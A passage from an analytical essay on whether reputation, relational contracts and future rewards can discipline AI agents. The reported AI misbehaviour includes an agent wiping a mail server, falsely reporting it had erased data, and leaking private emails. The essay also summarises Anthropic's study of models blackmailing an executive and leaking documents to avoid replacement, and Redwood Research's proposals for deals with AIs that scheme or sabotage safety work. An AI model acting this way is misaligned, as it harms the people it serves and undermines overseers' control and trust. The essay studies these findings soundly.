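These results are somewhat better than the theory predicts. Everyone knew which period was the last, and a purely selfish worker would make no effort in it. A firm that expected this would have no reason to reward effort in the period before, and the same reasoning would rule out cooperation in every earlier period. MacLeod and Malcomson describe an explanation from David Kreps and colleagues. If a few people cooperate whether or not it benefits them, a selfish person may do well to act like one of them for most of the game. If so, the threat of losing a partner works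 partly because some people would cooperate without it.

### Kenyan roses

*The Value of Relationships* (Macchiavello and Morjaria, 2015) studies exporters of Kenyan roses, many of whom sell directly to foreign wholesalers under arrangements that no court can enforce. Roses spoil quickly, so a buyer could refuse to pay by claiming they had arrived in poor condition, and the exporter could always deny it. Only 32 of the 74 producers surveyed had a written contract with their main buyer, and fewer than a third of those contracts had any terms on the volume, quality or timing of deliveries.

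Kenyan rose exporters can sell to regular buyers at fairly steady prices or at auction in the Netherlands, where prices jump around Valentine's Day. Each February, exporters could gain by sending roses they had promised to a regular buyer to the auction instead. Macchiavello and Morjaria used this temptation to estimate the value of these relationships. If neither side cheated in the week when the roses would have fetched the most at auction, the future of the relationship must have been worth at least as much as those roses. They applied the method to 189 established relationships between 56 exporters and 71 buyers, using customs records of Kenya's rose exports over four seasons. In the season before the post-election violence, the average relationship was worth at least 3.8 weeks of its usual sales.

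The same records let them check whether the limit on promises constrains trade. If the future value of a relationship is fixed, and the parties already trade as much as it can support, a 10% rise in the auction price should force them to cut the quantity by about 10%. Otherwise the temptation to break the promise would exceed the future value of the relationship. The estimated cut was 9.4%. This estimate is imprecise, since its standard error is compatible with a cut of between 2% and 17%, but it makes it unlikely that the limit had no effect.

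Older relationships were also more valuable, which the basic theory does not predict. When the lack of a court is the only problem in the model, the best agreement is the same in every period. Macchiavello and Morjaria therefore added a reputation for reliability. A buyer starts out unsure whether an exporter can deliver dependably, and each successful shipment makes him more confident.

Ethnic violence tested these relationships. It broke out in parts of Kenya after the disputed presidential election of December 2007, a few weeks before Valentine's Day, and none of the 74 producers had expected it. Producers in the affected regions reported that, on average, half of their workers were missing, compared with 1% elsewhere. They replaced only about one missing worker in twenty, and many paid higher overtime wages to those who remained. They could not fill all their orders, so they had to choose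 which buyers to serve.

Deliveries held up best in relationships that were neither new nor old. A new relationship was worth little to the exporter, so the exporter had little reason to make a costly effort to save it. In a somewhat older one, the exporter had a valuable relationship to lose and still had to convince the buyer of its reliability. Buyers who had received reliable shipments for years were unlikely to change their opinion of an exporter after one bad month, so the exporter risked less by disappointing them. Exporters do not acquire old and new buyers at random, so other differences between the relationships might explain some of the pattern. But neither a theory based only on the lack of enforcement nor one in which the parties insure each other against shocks accounts for it.

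### Why the principal has to be trustworthy

The rose buyers had to be reliable too, since they paid only after the flowers arrived. Macchiavello and Morjaria think buyers' reliability was less in doubt than exporters'. Kenyan exporters are concentrated in a few places, whereas the buyers are scattered over many countries. The exporters can warn one another about a buyer who cheats, so a buyer who refused to pay one exporter might lose the trust of several others.

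An employer who promises a bonus can gain credibility in the same way if his other workers would hear that he had broken his word. He is most tempted to break the promise after excellent work, when he owes the most, so it has to be believable even for the best possible result. A principal who promises to reward an AI system for good work has to make the promise believable too.

Paying a higher salary avoids the problem, since the worker no longer depends on the employer's goodwill for a bonus in December. But the salary has to be high enough that she has something to lose, and an employer who can easily replace workers may hold all the bargaining power. MacLeod and Malcomson argued in 1998 that the market helps determine which form of pay employers use. Where jobs are cheap to create, as in much service work, workers are scarce and can easily find another job, so employers use bonuses and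 have to be trusted to pay them. Where jobs are expensive to create, as in heavy industry, workers are plentiful and high wages make them afraid of losing their jobs. The $5 day in Ford's car factories fits this second case.

Promises about decisions are even harder to secure than promises about money. In a 1999 model by Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, a company gets its research laboratory to work harder by promising to market the laboratory's inventions, including some that would slightly reduce the company's other sales. But the company can overrule the laboratory at any time, and it will keep its promise only while the loss from the worst product it has agreed to market is smaller than the value of continued cooperation. If the company made the laboratory an independent firm, it could no longer overrule the laboratory, which might then market inventions that seriously harmed the company.

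Workers also have to judge how much the relationship is worth to the employer, who may mislead them. *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships* (Halac, 2012) models an employer who has the bargaining power and who alone knows her other options. She gains by pretending that those options are poor, because the relationship then looks more valuable to her and she can promise larger rewards. The worker responds with more effort, and she then refuses to pay.

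Sometimes the worker learns that an honest employer is about to lose his reason to pay. If the engineer hears that the factory has an even chance of closing each year, the largest promise she can believe falls to about $8,200. That is too little to make careful work worthwhile, so she may stop working carefully even though the owner has never missed a payment.

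## Which parts of these safeguards does an AI agent lack?

The promise of a December bonus could motivate the factory engineer in January because she would still be there in December to receive it. If the owner gave the maintenance work to an AI agent, it is not obvious who or what would be there to receive the bonus. "The agent" could mean a single session of work, a configured agent (a model together with its instructions and tools), or a model version (one fixed set of trained weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves). Two companies may also be involved, the operator that sets up and runs the agent and the developer that trained the model. A record of good or bad work could attach to any of these, and they differ in what they can keep and what they can lose.

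### One failed task

*AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, cites the case of an AI agent that reset a mail server to delete a single email. Suppose the agent was working for a dental practice that rented it from a small software firm, and the firm had built it on a large developer's model.

| Possible bearer of the record | What it keeps of the failure | What it can lose |
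|---|---|---|
| Session | The full text of what it did, until it closes | Nothing, since it ends with the task anyway |
| Configured agent | Any notes that the operator saves and loads into later sessions | Its permissions, or its place at the practice |
| Model version | Nothing, because use does not change its weights | One customer's use among many |
| Operator | Its logs and the practice's complaint | The practice's fees, other clients, perhaps a lawsuit |
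| Developer | Its own logs if it hosts the model, and any complaint that reaches it | A little revenue, or more if the story spreads |

A human technician who wiped the server would remember doing it, the practice would remember her name, and she would lose the client. When an AI agent wipes it, the session that made the mistake has the fullest record but nothing to lose, while the companies that can lose money may know little about what happened.

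The agent's own account of what it did may be unreliable. In another case that Cheong and colleagues cite, an agent told a researcher that it had deleted certain names from its memory, and later told another user that the record was gone. It had removed the names from a stored memory file, but they were still in the text of the session.

It is also hard to say who the agent is in law. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier draft of the same paper, sets out five ways to assign the legal roles of principal and agent to users, AI systems and companies. A traveller who asks an airline's booking system for a cheap flight is at best a third party dealing with the airline. When a literary agency uses AI to pitch a novice author's manuscript, the author has hired the agency. The draft concludes that only the company providing the service could plausibly be the agent in law.

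### Nothing to gain and nothing to lose

The threat of losing future work deters a worker only if she values the future and expects to earn a rent in it. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su 2026) models a personal AI agent that serves one principal over many tasks, and represents replacing the agent by setting its discount factor *δ* to zero. The multiplier on future rent, *δ*/(1−*δ*), is then also zero, so no future rent can deter the agent, however large. The same is true of a session that ends with its task.

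Some AI agents last longer than that. Su lists products that have an account, a mailbox and a long-term memory, all of which could carry a record from one week to the next. But users choose the permissions and buy the subscription, and neither depends on the agent's results, so the agent still has no rent to lose.

An AI agent has no property to forfeit either. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, give the example of a person told to spend up to $100 on overnight delivery. If he spends $150 and a court finds that he exceeded his authority, he owes the $50 difference. A software agent that made the same mistake would have no money of its own, so someone else would have to bear the loss.

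The gain from cheating is different too. The engineer was tempted to coast because careful work cost her $12,000 a year in effort, but an AI agent gains no time off by skipping half the tests on a program. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that most people dislike work, whereas a developer can in principle design an AI agent's goals so that it has no reason to shirk.

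When AI agents do bad work, a penalty often would not fix the cause. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, argues that the usual problem with human agents is motivation, while with AI agents it is often competence. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 including taxes and fees. Nobody had bribed it and it kept none of the money, so a fine would have had no gain to offset.

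An AI agent may have no motive even for conduct that looks like betrayal. Cheong and colleagues report that an agent disclosed 124 emails containing bank details, medical records and Social Security numbers after someone other than its owner said the request was urgent. A human clerk might do this for a bribe, and the fear of dismissal could outweigh the bribe. The agent received nothing for the emails. Its training had made it responsive to instructions, and it had no reliable way to check who was giving them.

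Sometimes an agent's behavior produces a real gain, but a company collects it. Many developers charge by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) points out that this creates an incentive to produce needlessly long responses. The extra revenue goes to the developer, so a threat to the developer's income is the one that might work.

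### Records and copies

People can learn about an AI agent's conduct in more detail than about a person's. Kolt notes that developers can design AI agents to record their activities automatically, and that researchers can run experiments on them that would be impossible with humans. But the operator decides which records to keep and who may see them. The dental practice knows that its emails are gone, but it probably cannot see what instructions and permissions the software firm gave the agent.

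Without those records it is hard to know whom to blame. Cheong and colleagues observe that the same harmful result could come from poor testing, from a risk that a company knew about and ignored, or from a deliberate trade-off to prevent some greater harm. These cases look much the same to an outsider. If the practice blames the model when the fault lay in the software firm's instructions, the developer wrongly loses a customer and the firm goes unpunished. Confusion about blame therefore lowers *p* in the deterrence formula for everyone involved.

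A record may also become separated from the system that earned it. The software firm could rename its agent, or keep the name and replace the model. Hadfield and Koh note that courts and credit rating agencies rely on systems of legal identity and registration, and that nothing comparable yet exists for AI agents. An agent's controller may also be able to abandon a damaged identity and start again under a new one, a possibility that *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models.

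Dismissal does less to prevent mistakes when an AI agent is one of many copies of a model. If the factory owner dismisses a careless engineer, her colleagues will hear about it and may take more care, and her replacement may be better. Dropping the dental practice's agent doesn't change how other copies of the model behave, and a fresh copy with the same instructions and tools is just as likely to make the same mistake. Yet one copy's failure is evidence about all the others, including copies that unrelated firms run for quite different purposes.

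Finally, people can act on an agent's bad record, but the penalty falls on others. When the practice cancels its subscription, the software firm loses the fee and the developer loses a little revenue. Kolt adds that switching off an agent may also harm the principal if important work depends on it. The companies may respond by testing more carefully, which would help the next customer. But they would do so to protect their own income, and this discipline reaches the agent only through the changes they make to it.

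### Would a career matter to a model that wanted one?

Holmström's theory of human managers suggests, if it extends to AI agents, that an agent would have little career incentive even if it cared about its future pay. In the theory, the incentive fades as employers learn how able a manager is. Employers could learn this quickly about a model version, because its weights are fixed and many copies can run at once, building up a long record in days.

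In the earlier example, the weight on the newest result fell from one third to one twelfth over ten results. By the same rule, the 1,001st result has a weight of about one in a thousand. A copy with one more job ahead, whose version already has 1,000 known results, would choose an effort of about 0.0009, compared with 0.3 for a worker with no record.

This calculation assumes that the copy cares only about its own next job. If it cared about the pay of every copy, its tiny effect on the estimate would count once for each job still to come. Its effort would be about 0.09 with 100 jobs in the next period and about 0.9 with 1,000. The incentive would then depend on how much work the version had ahead of it relative to the work already on its record, and it would still fade as the version approached retirement. A model would need an unusual kind of self-interest to count the other copies' pay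 as its own, but the developer does earn money from every copy.

The calculation also assumes that principals see all the results and that every task tests the same ability. In practice, they might know well how a version drafts emails but have little idea what it does when it controls a mail server. A model with career concerns would have more reason to put effort into the unfamiliar task.

### Should an AI agent have something to lose?

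Cheong and colleagues argue that agency law, which governs people who act for others, enforces loyalty through the agent's self-interest. A human agent who betrays a client risks her reputation, income, assets and freedom. Current AI agents have none of these to lose, so holding the AI itself liable would not make it behave better.

A corporation, like an AI agent, has no body to imprison, but the law can deter it because it has assets and acts through people whose jobs and shares suffer when it pays a fine. This suggests directing the threat of punishment at the companies behind an AI agent. Cheong and colleagues agree that whoever can best manage the risk should be responsible, but they doubt that the ordinary rule of employer liability can achieve this. Courts applying that rule ask whether an employee was acting within the scope of the job, and they look for personal motives or failings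 such as drunkenness, tests that make little sense for software.

Kolt reaches a similar conclusion about incentives, and also doubts that monitoring and enforcement will work as they do for people. Human supervisors cannot easily follow systems that work faster than they do, and using other AI agents as monitors repeats the same risks. Social stigma does not deter a system that is insensitive to it. Kolt warns that trying to solve the problem by building an agent that values its own money or freedom could backfire. An agent that valued money might compete with its principal for it, which is the conflict that agency law exists to control. An agent that valued its freedom might resist being shut down.

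Su proposes non-monetary rewards for agents, with an agent's record determining its computing budget, its memory, the tools it may use and how often somebody checks its work. Su argues that such a reward is an incentive only if it depends on verified results and the agent can use it when deciding how to act, so a larger budget that the agent cannot spend would not count. The proposal only partly answers Kolt's objection, because Su accepts that the design must also limit any incentive towards self-preservation. Su has tested the full scheme only in simulation.

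Zhang and colleagues seem to disagree with all of this. They call reputation a "disciplining force" and model AI agents as strategic workers. Each agent chooses which jobs to accept and how much computing power to use on them, to maximise its discounted profit over many periods. Good work improves its reputation, and clients then pay it more. An agent might even accept a badly paid job for experience that would be valuable later.

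The result follows from the assumption that the agent seeks profit. Zhang and colleagues are describing a market they expect to develop, and they acknowledge that people make most decisions about hiring AI agents today. If the profit goes to a company, their economic model describes the company's reason to protect its name. As they note, AI models already have reputations, based on benchmark scores and word of mouth, that affect which models people use. But such a reputation can help clients select a better model without disciplining the model, because it gives the model nothing to protect.

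Hadfield and Koh compare an AI designer's problem to an incomplete contract, because a designer cannot specify a goal that covers every situation, just as the power plant could not list every impurity in its coal. They conclude that AI agents pursue goals, but nobody can be sure which ones. This weakens the hope of building an agent that never shirks. For example, an agent tirelessly committed to closing support tickets might close them without solving anyone's problem.

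People fill such gaps with relational contracts, which Hadfield and Koh argue are hard to reproduce for AI agents. These informal agreements usually work because one side can reward the other with money, which a person can spend on whatever she wants. Developers usually train AI agents for narrow goals, such as increasing the number of customers served. The factory owner could offer the engineer $15,000, but an agent trained only to serve more customers has no use for a bonus. Hadfield and Koh ask whether some form of money or record-keeping could serve the same purpose for AI agents, but leave the question open.

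### Training acts on past conduct

Developers reward and penalise their models during training, which can look like paying a wage. Riedl and Desai describe the usual process. The developer first adjusts the model's weights until it predicts the next word well in a huge body of existing text, then trains it on examples of preferred responses. Later, a scoring program, often trained on human judgments, rates the model's responses, and the developer adjusts the weights again to make highly rated kinds of response more likely.

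Engineers call these ratings rewards, but a rating only changes the model's weights. The model does not collect ratings to spend later. Once the developer has released a version, its weights stay the same, so the dental practice's complaint does not change them, nor does it lower a score the agent was trying to raise. If an agent checks its work before deleting anything, it does so because training made checking more likely. Training is more like an upbringing than a bonus, and among the ordinary safeguards it most resembles conscience.

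Training an agent to behave well has some advantages over promising it a bonus. Training does not depend on a valuable future relationship, so it can work in a single dealing between strangers, and the principal does not have to make a believable promise. But a worker who fears losing a client can work out for herself what would upset him, so a technician does not need to be told not to wipe his server. Training has to produce the right conduct even in situations the developer may not have considered, and Kolt notes that AI agents are particularly likely to fail on tasks outside their training data.

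A developer can use an agent's failure to train the next model. Future customers may then get a better agent, but the version that made the mistake does not change. Training might also have taught a model to imitate people who care about their future, so that it behaves as if it had something to lose. Experiments are needed to find out whether models behave this way.

### What is gained without career motives

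Holmström concluded that career motives can be "beneficial as well as detrimental", depending on how closely the manager's interest in his reputation matches the firm's interest in its returns. An AI agent without career motives also won't behave badly because of them.

An AI agent has no retirement problem, because a model version has the same weights a week before the developer withdraws it as on the day of its release. Its operator may have one, since a software firm that is about to close has less reason to read the logs or pay for a good model.

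A young fund manager may hold the same stocks as his colleagues to protect his job. An AI agent has no such career reason to copy others, but copies of one model can still agree because they make the same mistakes. Hadfield and Koh warn that their errors may be more closely correlated than human errors, and so less likely to cancel out. An investor who consults three advisers built on the same model may get the same wrong answer from all three.

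An AI agent also has no pay rise to win by flattering the boss, unlike Prendergast's market analyst. But training can give it a similar habit if the people who rate its responses prefer to hear that they are right. Su notes that models trained on human preferences can show this tendency, which researchers call sycophancy. The slant comes from earlier raters, so a new principal cannot remove it by promising that an honest report will do the agent no harm.

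The draft paper *Agents Aren't Agents* argues that an AI agent's loyalty is divided from the beginning, because the developer, the host and the operator have all shaped its behaviour before the user types anything. This is its reply to the belief that an AI agent is more loyal than a human because it has no self-interest and is never tempted. An agent without self-interest can still serve the interests of those who shaped it. For example, a booking agent with no career to protect may recommend the hotel that pays its operator a commission.

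The clearest gain is in information. In the earlier example, ten results reduce an employer's uncertainty about a worker's ability, measured as a variance, to a sixth of its starting level. With 1,000 results from one model version, it falls to 0.2% of that level. A principal can use this information to choose between versions or decide which tasks to hand over, whether or not concern for reputation affects the model's behavior.

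But a good average can hide occasional disasters. Cheong and colleagues cite a 2026 evaluation of 14 leading agents, which found that 18 months of gains in accuracy had not made the agents more reliable, and that an agent able to solve a task often failed on another attempt. The dental practice could test its agent a hundred times on a copy of the mail server, but if the agent wipes the server once in a thousand attempts, the test has only about a 10% chance of revealing this.

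## Do AI agents respond to the prospect of future gain or loss?

An AI agent with nothing to lose may still behave as if it had something to lose. A language model learns from text that people wrote, and the people in that text often fear for their jobs, look after regular customers and work harder for a bonus. A model told that a careless report will lose it the client may therefore write the report a worried consultant would write. An operator can also instruct the agent to pursue future gains, for example by telling a purchasing agent to earn as much as it can over the coming year. The agent would not own the money, but the principal would only care whether it did the work well.

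An AI agent that imitates concern about future gain or loss is less dependable than one with a real stake. It might keep working carefully for a reward that doesn't exist, or stop because the offer is worded differently. Researchers cannot predict which it will do from rents and discount factors, so they have to observe agents in situations where current behavior has later consequences.

### Games with and without a future

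Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, had AI models play four social dilemmas, games where each player gains by being selfish although everyone would do better if all cooperated. In the best-known one, the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get two points each and two defectors get one each. If only one player defects, the defector gets three points and the cooperator gets none.

The other games involve the same conflict. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5 and the lower bidder earns more, so each wants to undercut the other until both name $2. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns. In the public goods game, three players decide whether to pay into a common pot.

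The players were OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and older GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the small open model Qwen3-30B, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which counted as two models because it played both with and without a reasoning step. Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximise its own points. This instruction supplied the self-interest that AI agents otherwise lack, so the experiment shows whether a model can act on a stake it is assigned, but not whether it has one of its own.

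When the models played a single game, the five newer ones nearly always defected. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it contributed nothing in about 80% of cases.

Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules in four ways:

- **Repetition.** The same players met again and could see the last three rounds. After each round there was a 0.8 chance of another.
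- **Reputation.** The chance of another round was the same, but each player met new partners every time and saw what they had done in recent rounds. In a fuller version, it also saw how those partners' earlier partners had behaved.
- **Mediation.** Players could hand their move to a mediator whose plan they knew in advance. The plan might be to cooperate if both players delegated, and to defect if only one did.
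- **Contracts.** Players could agree on payments that depended on what each of them did.

For mediation and contracts, the models wrote the proposals themselves and voted on them.

In theory, all four changes can make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish player. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects against a cooperator gains one point now but loses one point in every later round if the others then stop cooperating. The chance of another round acts as the discount factor, so if that chance is 0.8, the expected future loss is four points. The loss outweighs the gain whenever the chance is above 0.5. But universal defection also remains a stable outcome under all four changes, so cooperation isn't guaranteed.

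Scores in the table are averages over the four games, where 0 is the result if everyone defects and 1 is the result if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which users keep switching to the best-scoring models.

| Rules | Average score | Score after users switch models |
|---|---|---|
| Single game | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition with the same partners | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | not calculated |
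| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Reputation was the weakest of the four, and more information made it worse. The models' treatment of each other helps to explain why. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner who had just defected, but they also cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record yet. A player therefore had little to gain from building a good record.

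The models' written reasoning fits this. They sometimes mentioned returning a favour when they played the same partner again, but not under reputation. They expressed uncertainty about the other players' intentions in 58% of cases. Tewolde and colleagues add that when partners keep changing, a few defectors may be enough to undermine cooperation for everyone. People seem to behave differently. In one earlier experiment, they gave more when help was passed on to a stranger than when it was returned to the giver. However, that experiment used a different game, and people in it were passing on help they had received, not rewarding someone else's good record.

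The results also went in the wrong direction when Tewolde and colleagues varied the chance of another round in the prisoner's dilemma. The reputation rules worked better when another round was less likely, which is hard to explain if the models were weighing future losses. Losing one point in every later round is equivalent to losing 2.3 points today if the chance of another round is 0.7, and 9 points if it is 0.9, so a player who weighed the future would have more reason to protect its reputation at 0.9. Repetition worked equally well at every value they tried, as expected, since all the values were above the 0.5 that cooperation needs. Shorter records also worked better, possibly because models handle long histories badly.

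In the simulation of users switching between models, selection alone raised the average score in repeated games from 0.59 to 0.99. No model changed its behaviour, but models that others could exploit, or that provoked others into defecting, lost users. In single games the same process drove out GPT-4o, the most cooperative model, and left everyone slightly worse off. Choosing the best-performing agent therefore favours honest agents only if the rules already reward honesty. Tewolde and colleagues could not run this simulation for reputation, because scores in that setting depend on a changing mix of partners.

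Contracts did best. If two players in the prisoner's dilemma agree that a defector gives the other player two points, someone who defects against a cooperator gets one point instead of three, and cooperation is the better choice whatever the other player does. The models were fairly good at writing such terms, and about 81% of the contracts they proposed for the prisoner's dilemma made cooperation at least as good as defection in every case.

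But the experimenters carried out these contracts automatically, and the game recorded every move. The software contractor's client could not use such a contract, because skipped tests leave no trace that it could refer to. Mediation has a similar limit, because the players must trust a third party to move for them and to follow its published plan. The mechanisms that worked best for AI agents therefore most resemble formal contracts, which people can already use where conduct is verifiable.

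### Sellers who know more than their buyers

A repairer usually knows more than the customer about what is wrong. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, simulated a market of this kind, with copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as both buyers and sellers. Each of the four buyers had a problem that was equally likely to be big or small, and only the four sellers could tell which. An expensive treatment cost the seller $6 and always worked, while a cheap one cost $2 and fixed only small problems. Having the problem solved was worth $10 to the buyer, who could also stay out of the market and earn $1.60.

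Sellers could cheat by giving the cheap treatment for a big problem (under-treatment), giving the expensive one for a small problem (over-treatment), or giving the cheap one and charging for the expensive one (overcharging). Buyers could not see which treatment they had received, but they could see their own earnings, so a buyer whose problem remained unsolved could work out that it had been under-treated.

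Each market ran for 16 rounds, with 15 markets for each set of conditions. In half of the markets, sellers kept the same labels throughout, so a buyer could avoid a seller that had failed it. In the other half, the labels changed every round. Buyers saw only their own past dealings and learned nothing about sellers from one another. Erlei and Meub varied the sellers' instructions. Some sellers had no stated objective, and others were told to maximise their own earnings, to care only about fairness between themselves and the buyer, or to maximise the two sides' combined earnings.

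The table gives the estimated change, in percentage points, in how often sellers intended to cheat when buyers could recognise them.

| Seller's objective | Under-treatment | Over-treatment | Overcharging |
|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | −5.7 | not reported | −2.1 |
| Own earnings | −0.4 (not significant) | not reported | −1.8 |
| Fairness | +1.3 (not significant) | +21.6 | +0.2 (not significant) |
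| Combined earnings | −7.4 | +11.3 | −11.7 |

Sellers who pursued their own earnings hardly changed when buyers could recognise them, although a visible record should discipline them most. They under-treated almost every buyer with a big problem either way. Sellers with no stated objective improved slightly, but still under-treated 87% of the time. The effect on their overcharging is less certain, because a separate comparison with human markets in the same paper shows it rising from 62% to 100% when buyers could recognise them.

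Erlei and Meub compared their results with a human experiment that had almost the same rules. In that experiment, under-treatment fell from 73% to 64% and overcharging from 79% to 62% when buyers could recognise sellers. As in Brown and colleagues' laboratory job market, everyone knew which round was the last, so purely selfish people would have ignored reputation from the start. But in both experiments, people behaved better when others could recognise them.

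AI buyers gave the sellers no reason to improve. They chose mainly by price, and kept returning to sellers who had cheated them as long as the price was low. When sellers were identifiable and pursued their own earnings, a buyer paid about $4.10 on average for a cheap treatment that worked half the time. The buyer's expected gain after paying was about $0.90 a round, less than the $1.60 from not trading. The four buyers together earned $55 over 16 rounds and would have earned $102 by never trading.

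Under-treated buyers could tell that they had been cheated because their problem remained. But if they return next round anyway, the seller loses no rent, so even certain discovery does not deter it. Low prices also brought the cheating sellers plenty of business. Each active seller in these AI markets served roughly three of the four buyers, compared with about one and a half in the human markets. An operator that sends an AI agent to buy services would need to make sure the agent stops buying from suppliers that fail it.

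Being able to identify sellers did not reliably help buyers either. When sellers had no stated objective, the buyers earned $184 if they could identify sellers and $103 if they could not. When sellers pursued their own earnings, the buyers earned $55 if they could identify sellers and $160 if they could not. Much of this second gap probably comes from something other than reputation, such as how many buyers happened to have small problems, because prices and under-treatment were almost the same whether or not sellers were identifiable.

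One sentence of instruction changed the sellers' behaviour far more than a visible record did. Under-treatment was close to 100% when sellers pursued their own earnings, but between 2% and 6% when their instructions mentioned fairness or the combined total. However, the operator writes the instruction, and honesty costs it money. When sellers were identifiable, a fair one earned about $0.93 a round and one with no stated objective earned about $2.17. Sellers who maximised the combined total lost about $60 between them over the 16 rounds. Because these buyers were unwilling to leave dishonest sellers, an operator who cares about profit would have little reason to choose such instructions.

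Erlei and Meub tested only one model, which played both buyers and sellers. Buyers that ran on another model, or that were told to drop any seller who failed them, might have punished fraud.

### Threats in the prompt

Some users add threats to their requests, hoping for better answers. *Analysis of Threat-Based Manipulation in Large Language Models* (2025) covers models from the Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini families and reports strong statistical links between threats and changes in performance. Its design cannot establish that the threats caused the changes, and the companies hosting the models may have filtered or altered some responses. Even a proven effect would be hard to interpret, because a threat also implies that the task is important.

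Being replaced is the closest thing an AI agent has to dismissal. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, a 2025 study, tested 16 models from several developers by having each manage the email of a fictional company, where it could send messages without approval. In the main scenario, the emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model later that day. The researchers designed the scenario so that blackmailing him looked like the only way to stop the replacement.

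The experiment varied whether the model faced replacement and whether the company was abandoning a goal the model had been instructed to pursue. When both applied, most of the models blackmailed the executive in a majority of runs, and Claude Opus 4 did so in 96%. No model blackmailed the executive when neither applied.

The models responded very differently to the threat of replacement alone, when the emails said that the new system would have exactly the same priorities and perform better. Claude Opus 4 still resorted to blackmail in 86% of runs, but GPT-4.1's rate fell from 80% to about zero, which suggests it had been protecting its assigned goal. The reason for Claude Opus 4's behaviour is less clear. In their written reasoning, models sometimes called self-preservation critical, sometimes doubted that the new system had the same priorities, and sometimes argued that shutting them down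 would harm the company. Anthropic suspects a mixture of these reasons and warns that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its decision.

A goal conflict could cause misconduct even without a threat. In another scenario, emails guaranteed that the model would keep its position, but the company was moving away from the model's assigned goal. All 16 models leaked confidential documents to a supposed rival in at least some runs.

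These results do not show that fear of replacement would make an AI agent work better. The threat of dismissal disciplines a worker because she can avoid dismissal by behaving well. Here the decision to replace the model was already final, so, like an employee on her last day, it could not save its job by behaving well. A fairer test of discipline would threaten to replace the agent only if it did poor work, and would then measure the work. The study gives some support to Kolt's warning that an agent that valued its freedom might resist being shut down. A threat of replacement that can motivate a model to work can also motivate it to attack whoever makes the threat.

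The percentages support only limited conclusions because the scenarios were staged. The researchers revised their prompts repeatedly to make two Claude models misbehave more often, and they deliberately removed the honest options. They found that models preferred ethical means when these were available, and at the time Anthropic knew of no such case in real use. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about newer ones.

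The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether it was in a test. When it wrote that the situation was real, it blackmailed in 55% of runs, compared with 6.5% when it wrote that it was being tested. This could mean that staged scenarios underestimate the problem. But the model concluded that it was in a test about three times as often as it concluded the opposite, and its written conclusion may not have determined its behaviour.

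When the researchers told Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage, its blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%. That is a large effect for one line of text, but a principal could not rely on the instruction to prevent blackmail.

### Offering an AI system a deal

If a model might act against its developer to avoid replacement or protect a goal, the developer could offer it something for cooperating instead. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), by Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris, sets out a plan for such deals. A schemer is an AI system that secretly works against the people in charge of it. An early schemer is one too weak to have a real chance of seizing power, a chance the researchers put at no more than 1%.

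Such a system should expect a more capable model to replace it soon, and that model may not share its aims. The system might therefore gain by bargaining with people. The developer would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests, and the AI could direct some of the money to causes it favours or spend it on computing power. In return, the AI would reveal that it was scheming, stop sabotaging safety research and report security weaknesses it knew about.

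AI systems cannot make contracts in their own name, so a bargain between a developer and a model would have to work largely as a relational contract. Under Levin's limit, nobody can credibly promise more than the future of the relationship is worth to them. Once a developer has the information it wanted and has retired the model, it has no further dealings with that model to protect. The multiplier on future gains is then zero, so the model has no reason to believe any promise from the developer.

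The developer might still care what later models think of it, because they could learn from their training data how it treated earlier ones, much as an employer's other workers hear about a withheld bonus. Redwood Research therefore recommends building a record now by paying promptly whenever a model can immediately show that it has kept its side of the deal. But the same training data will contain evidence that people break promises. Developers also sometimes train models on invented facts, so a model has good reason to suspect that an offer is invented too.

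A bigger offer can make up for some of this doubt. Suppose the AI would have to give up something it values at 10 to cooperate. If it sees a one-in-four chance that the developer will keep its promise, the offer has to exceed 40. But Redwood Research points out that an implausibly high offer may seem less credible. If doubling the offer to 80 halved the AI's confidence, the expected reward would stay at 10, so the larger offer would be no more persuasive.

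The foundation is meant to reduce this problem, because the developer pays at the start and the AI has to trust the trustees instead of the company. The law does little to bind trustees to serve an AI system, so Redwood Research would also choose trustees who care about the job.

People would have just as much trouble checking whether the AI kept its side of a deal. Engineers can easily confirm a reported security weakness by testing it, but it is very hard to prove that the AI has stopped sabotaging research or has held no good ideas back. Redwood Research proposes storing the model's weights and the records of its work, keeping most of the money in escrow, and letting future researchers with better tools decide whether it kept its word. The delay would only suit a patient AI, since one with a low discount factor would put little value on money that might arrive decades later.

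An AI system also has to remember what it promised. By default, a model forgets a negotiation when the session ends, while the people it negotiated with keep whatever it revealed. Other copies of the model would not know that a deal existed. Redwood Research suggests training the model on documents about the agreement, so that every copy knows its terms. This might still fail if the model's aims vary by context. A model might also claim to be scheming when it is not, so Redwood Research would pay only for real scheming and useful help, though it says there may be reasons to be more generous.

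*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends avoiding some of these obstacles by starting with deals that both sides can verifiably complete in the near term. A developer might pay for a report of one security weakness as soon as its engineers had confirmed it. Neither side would have to trust the other for long, and neither could gain much by cheating. This approach suits information that people can check, but it would do little to achieve the larger bargain's aim of preventing hidden sabotage.

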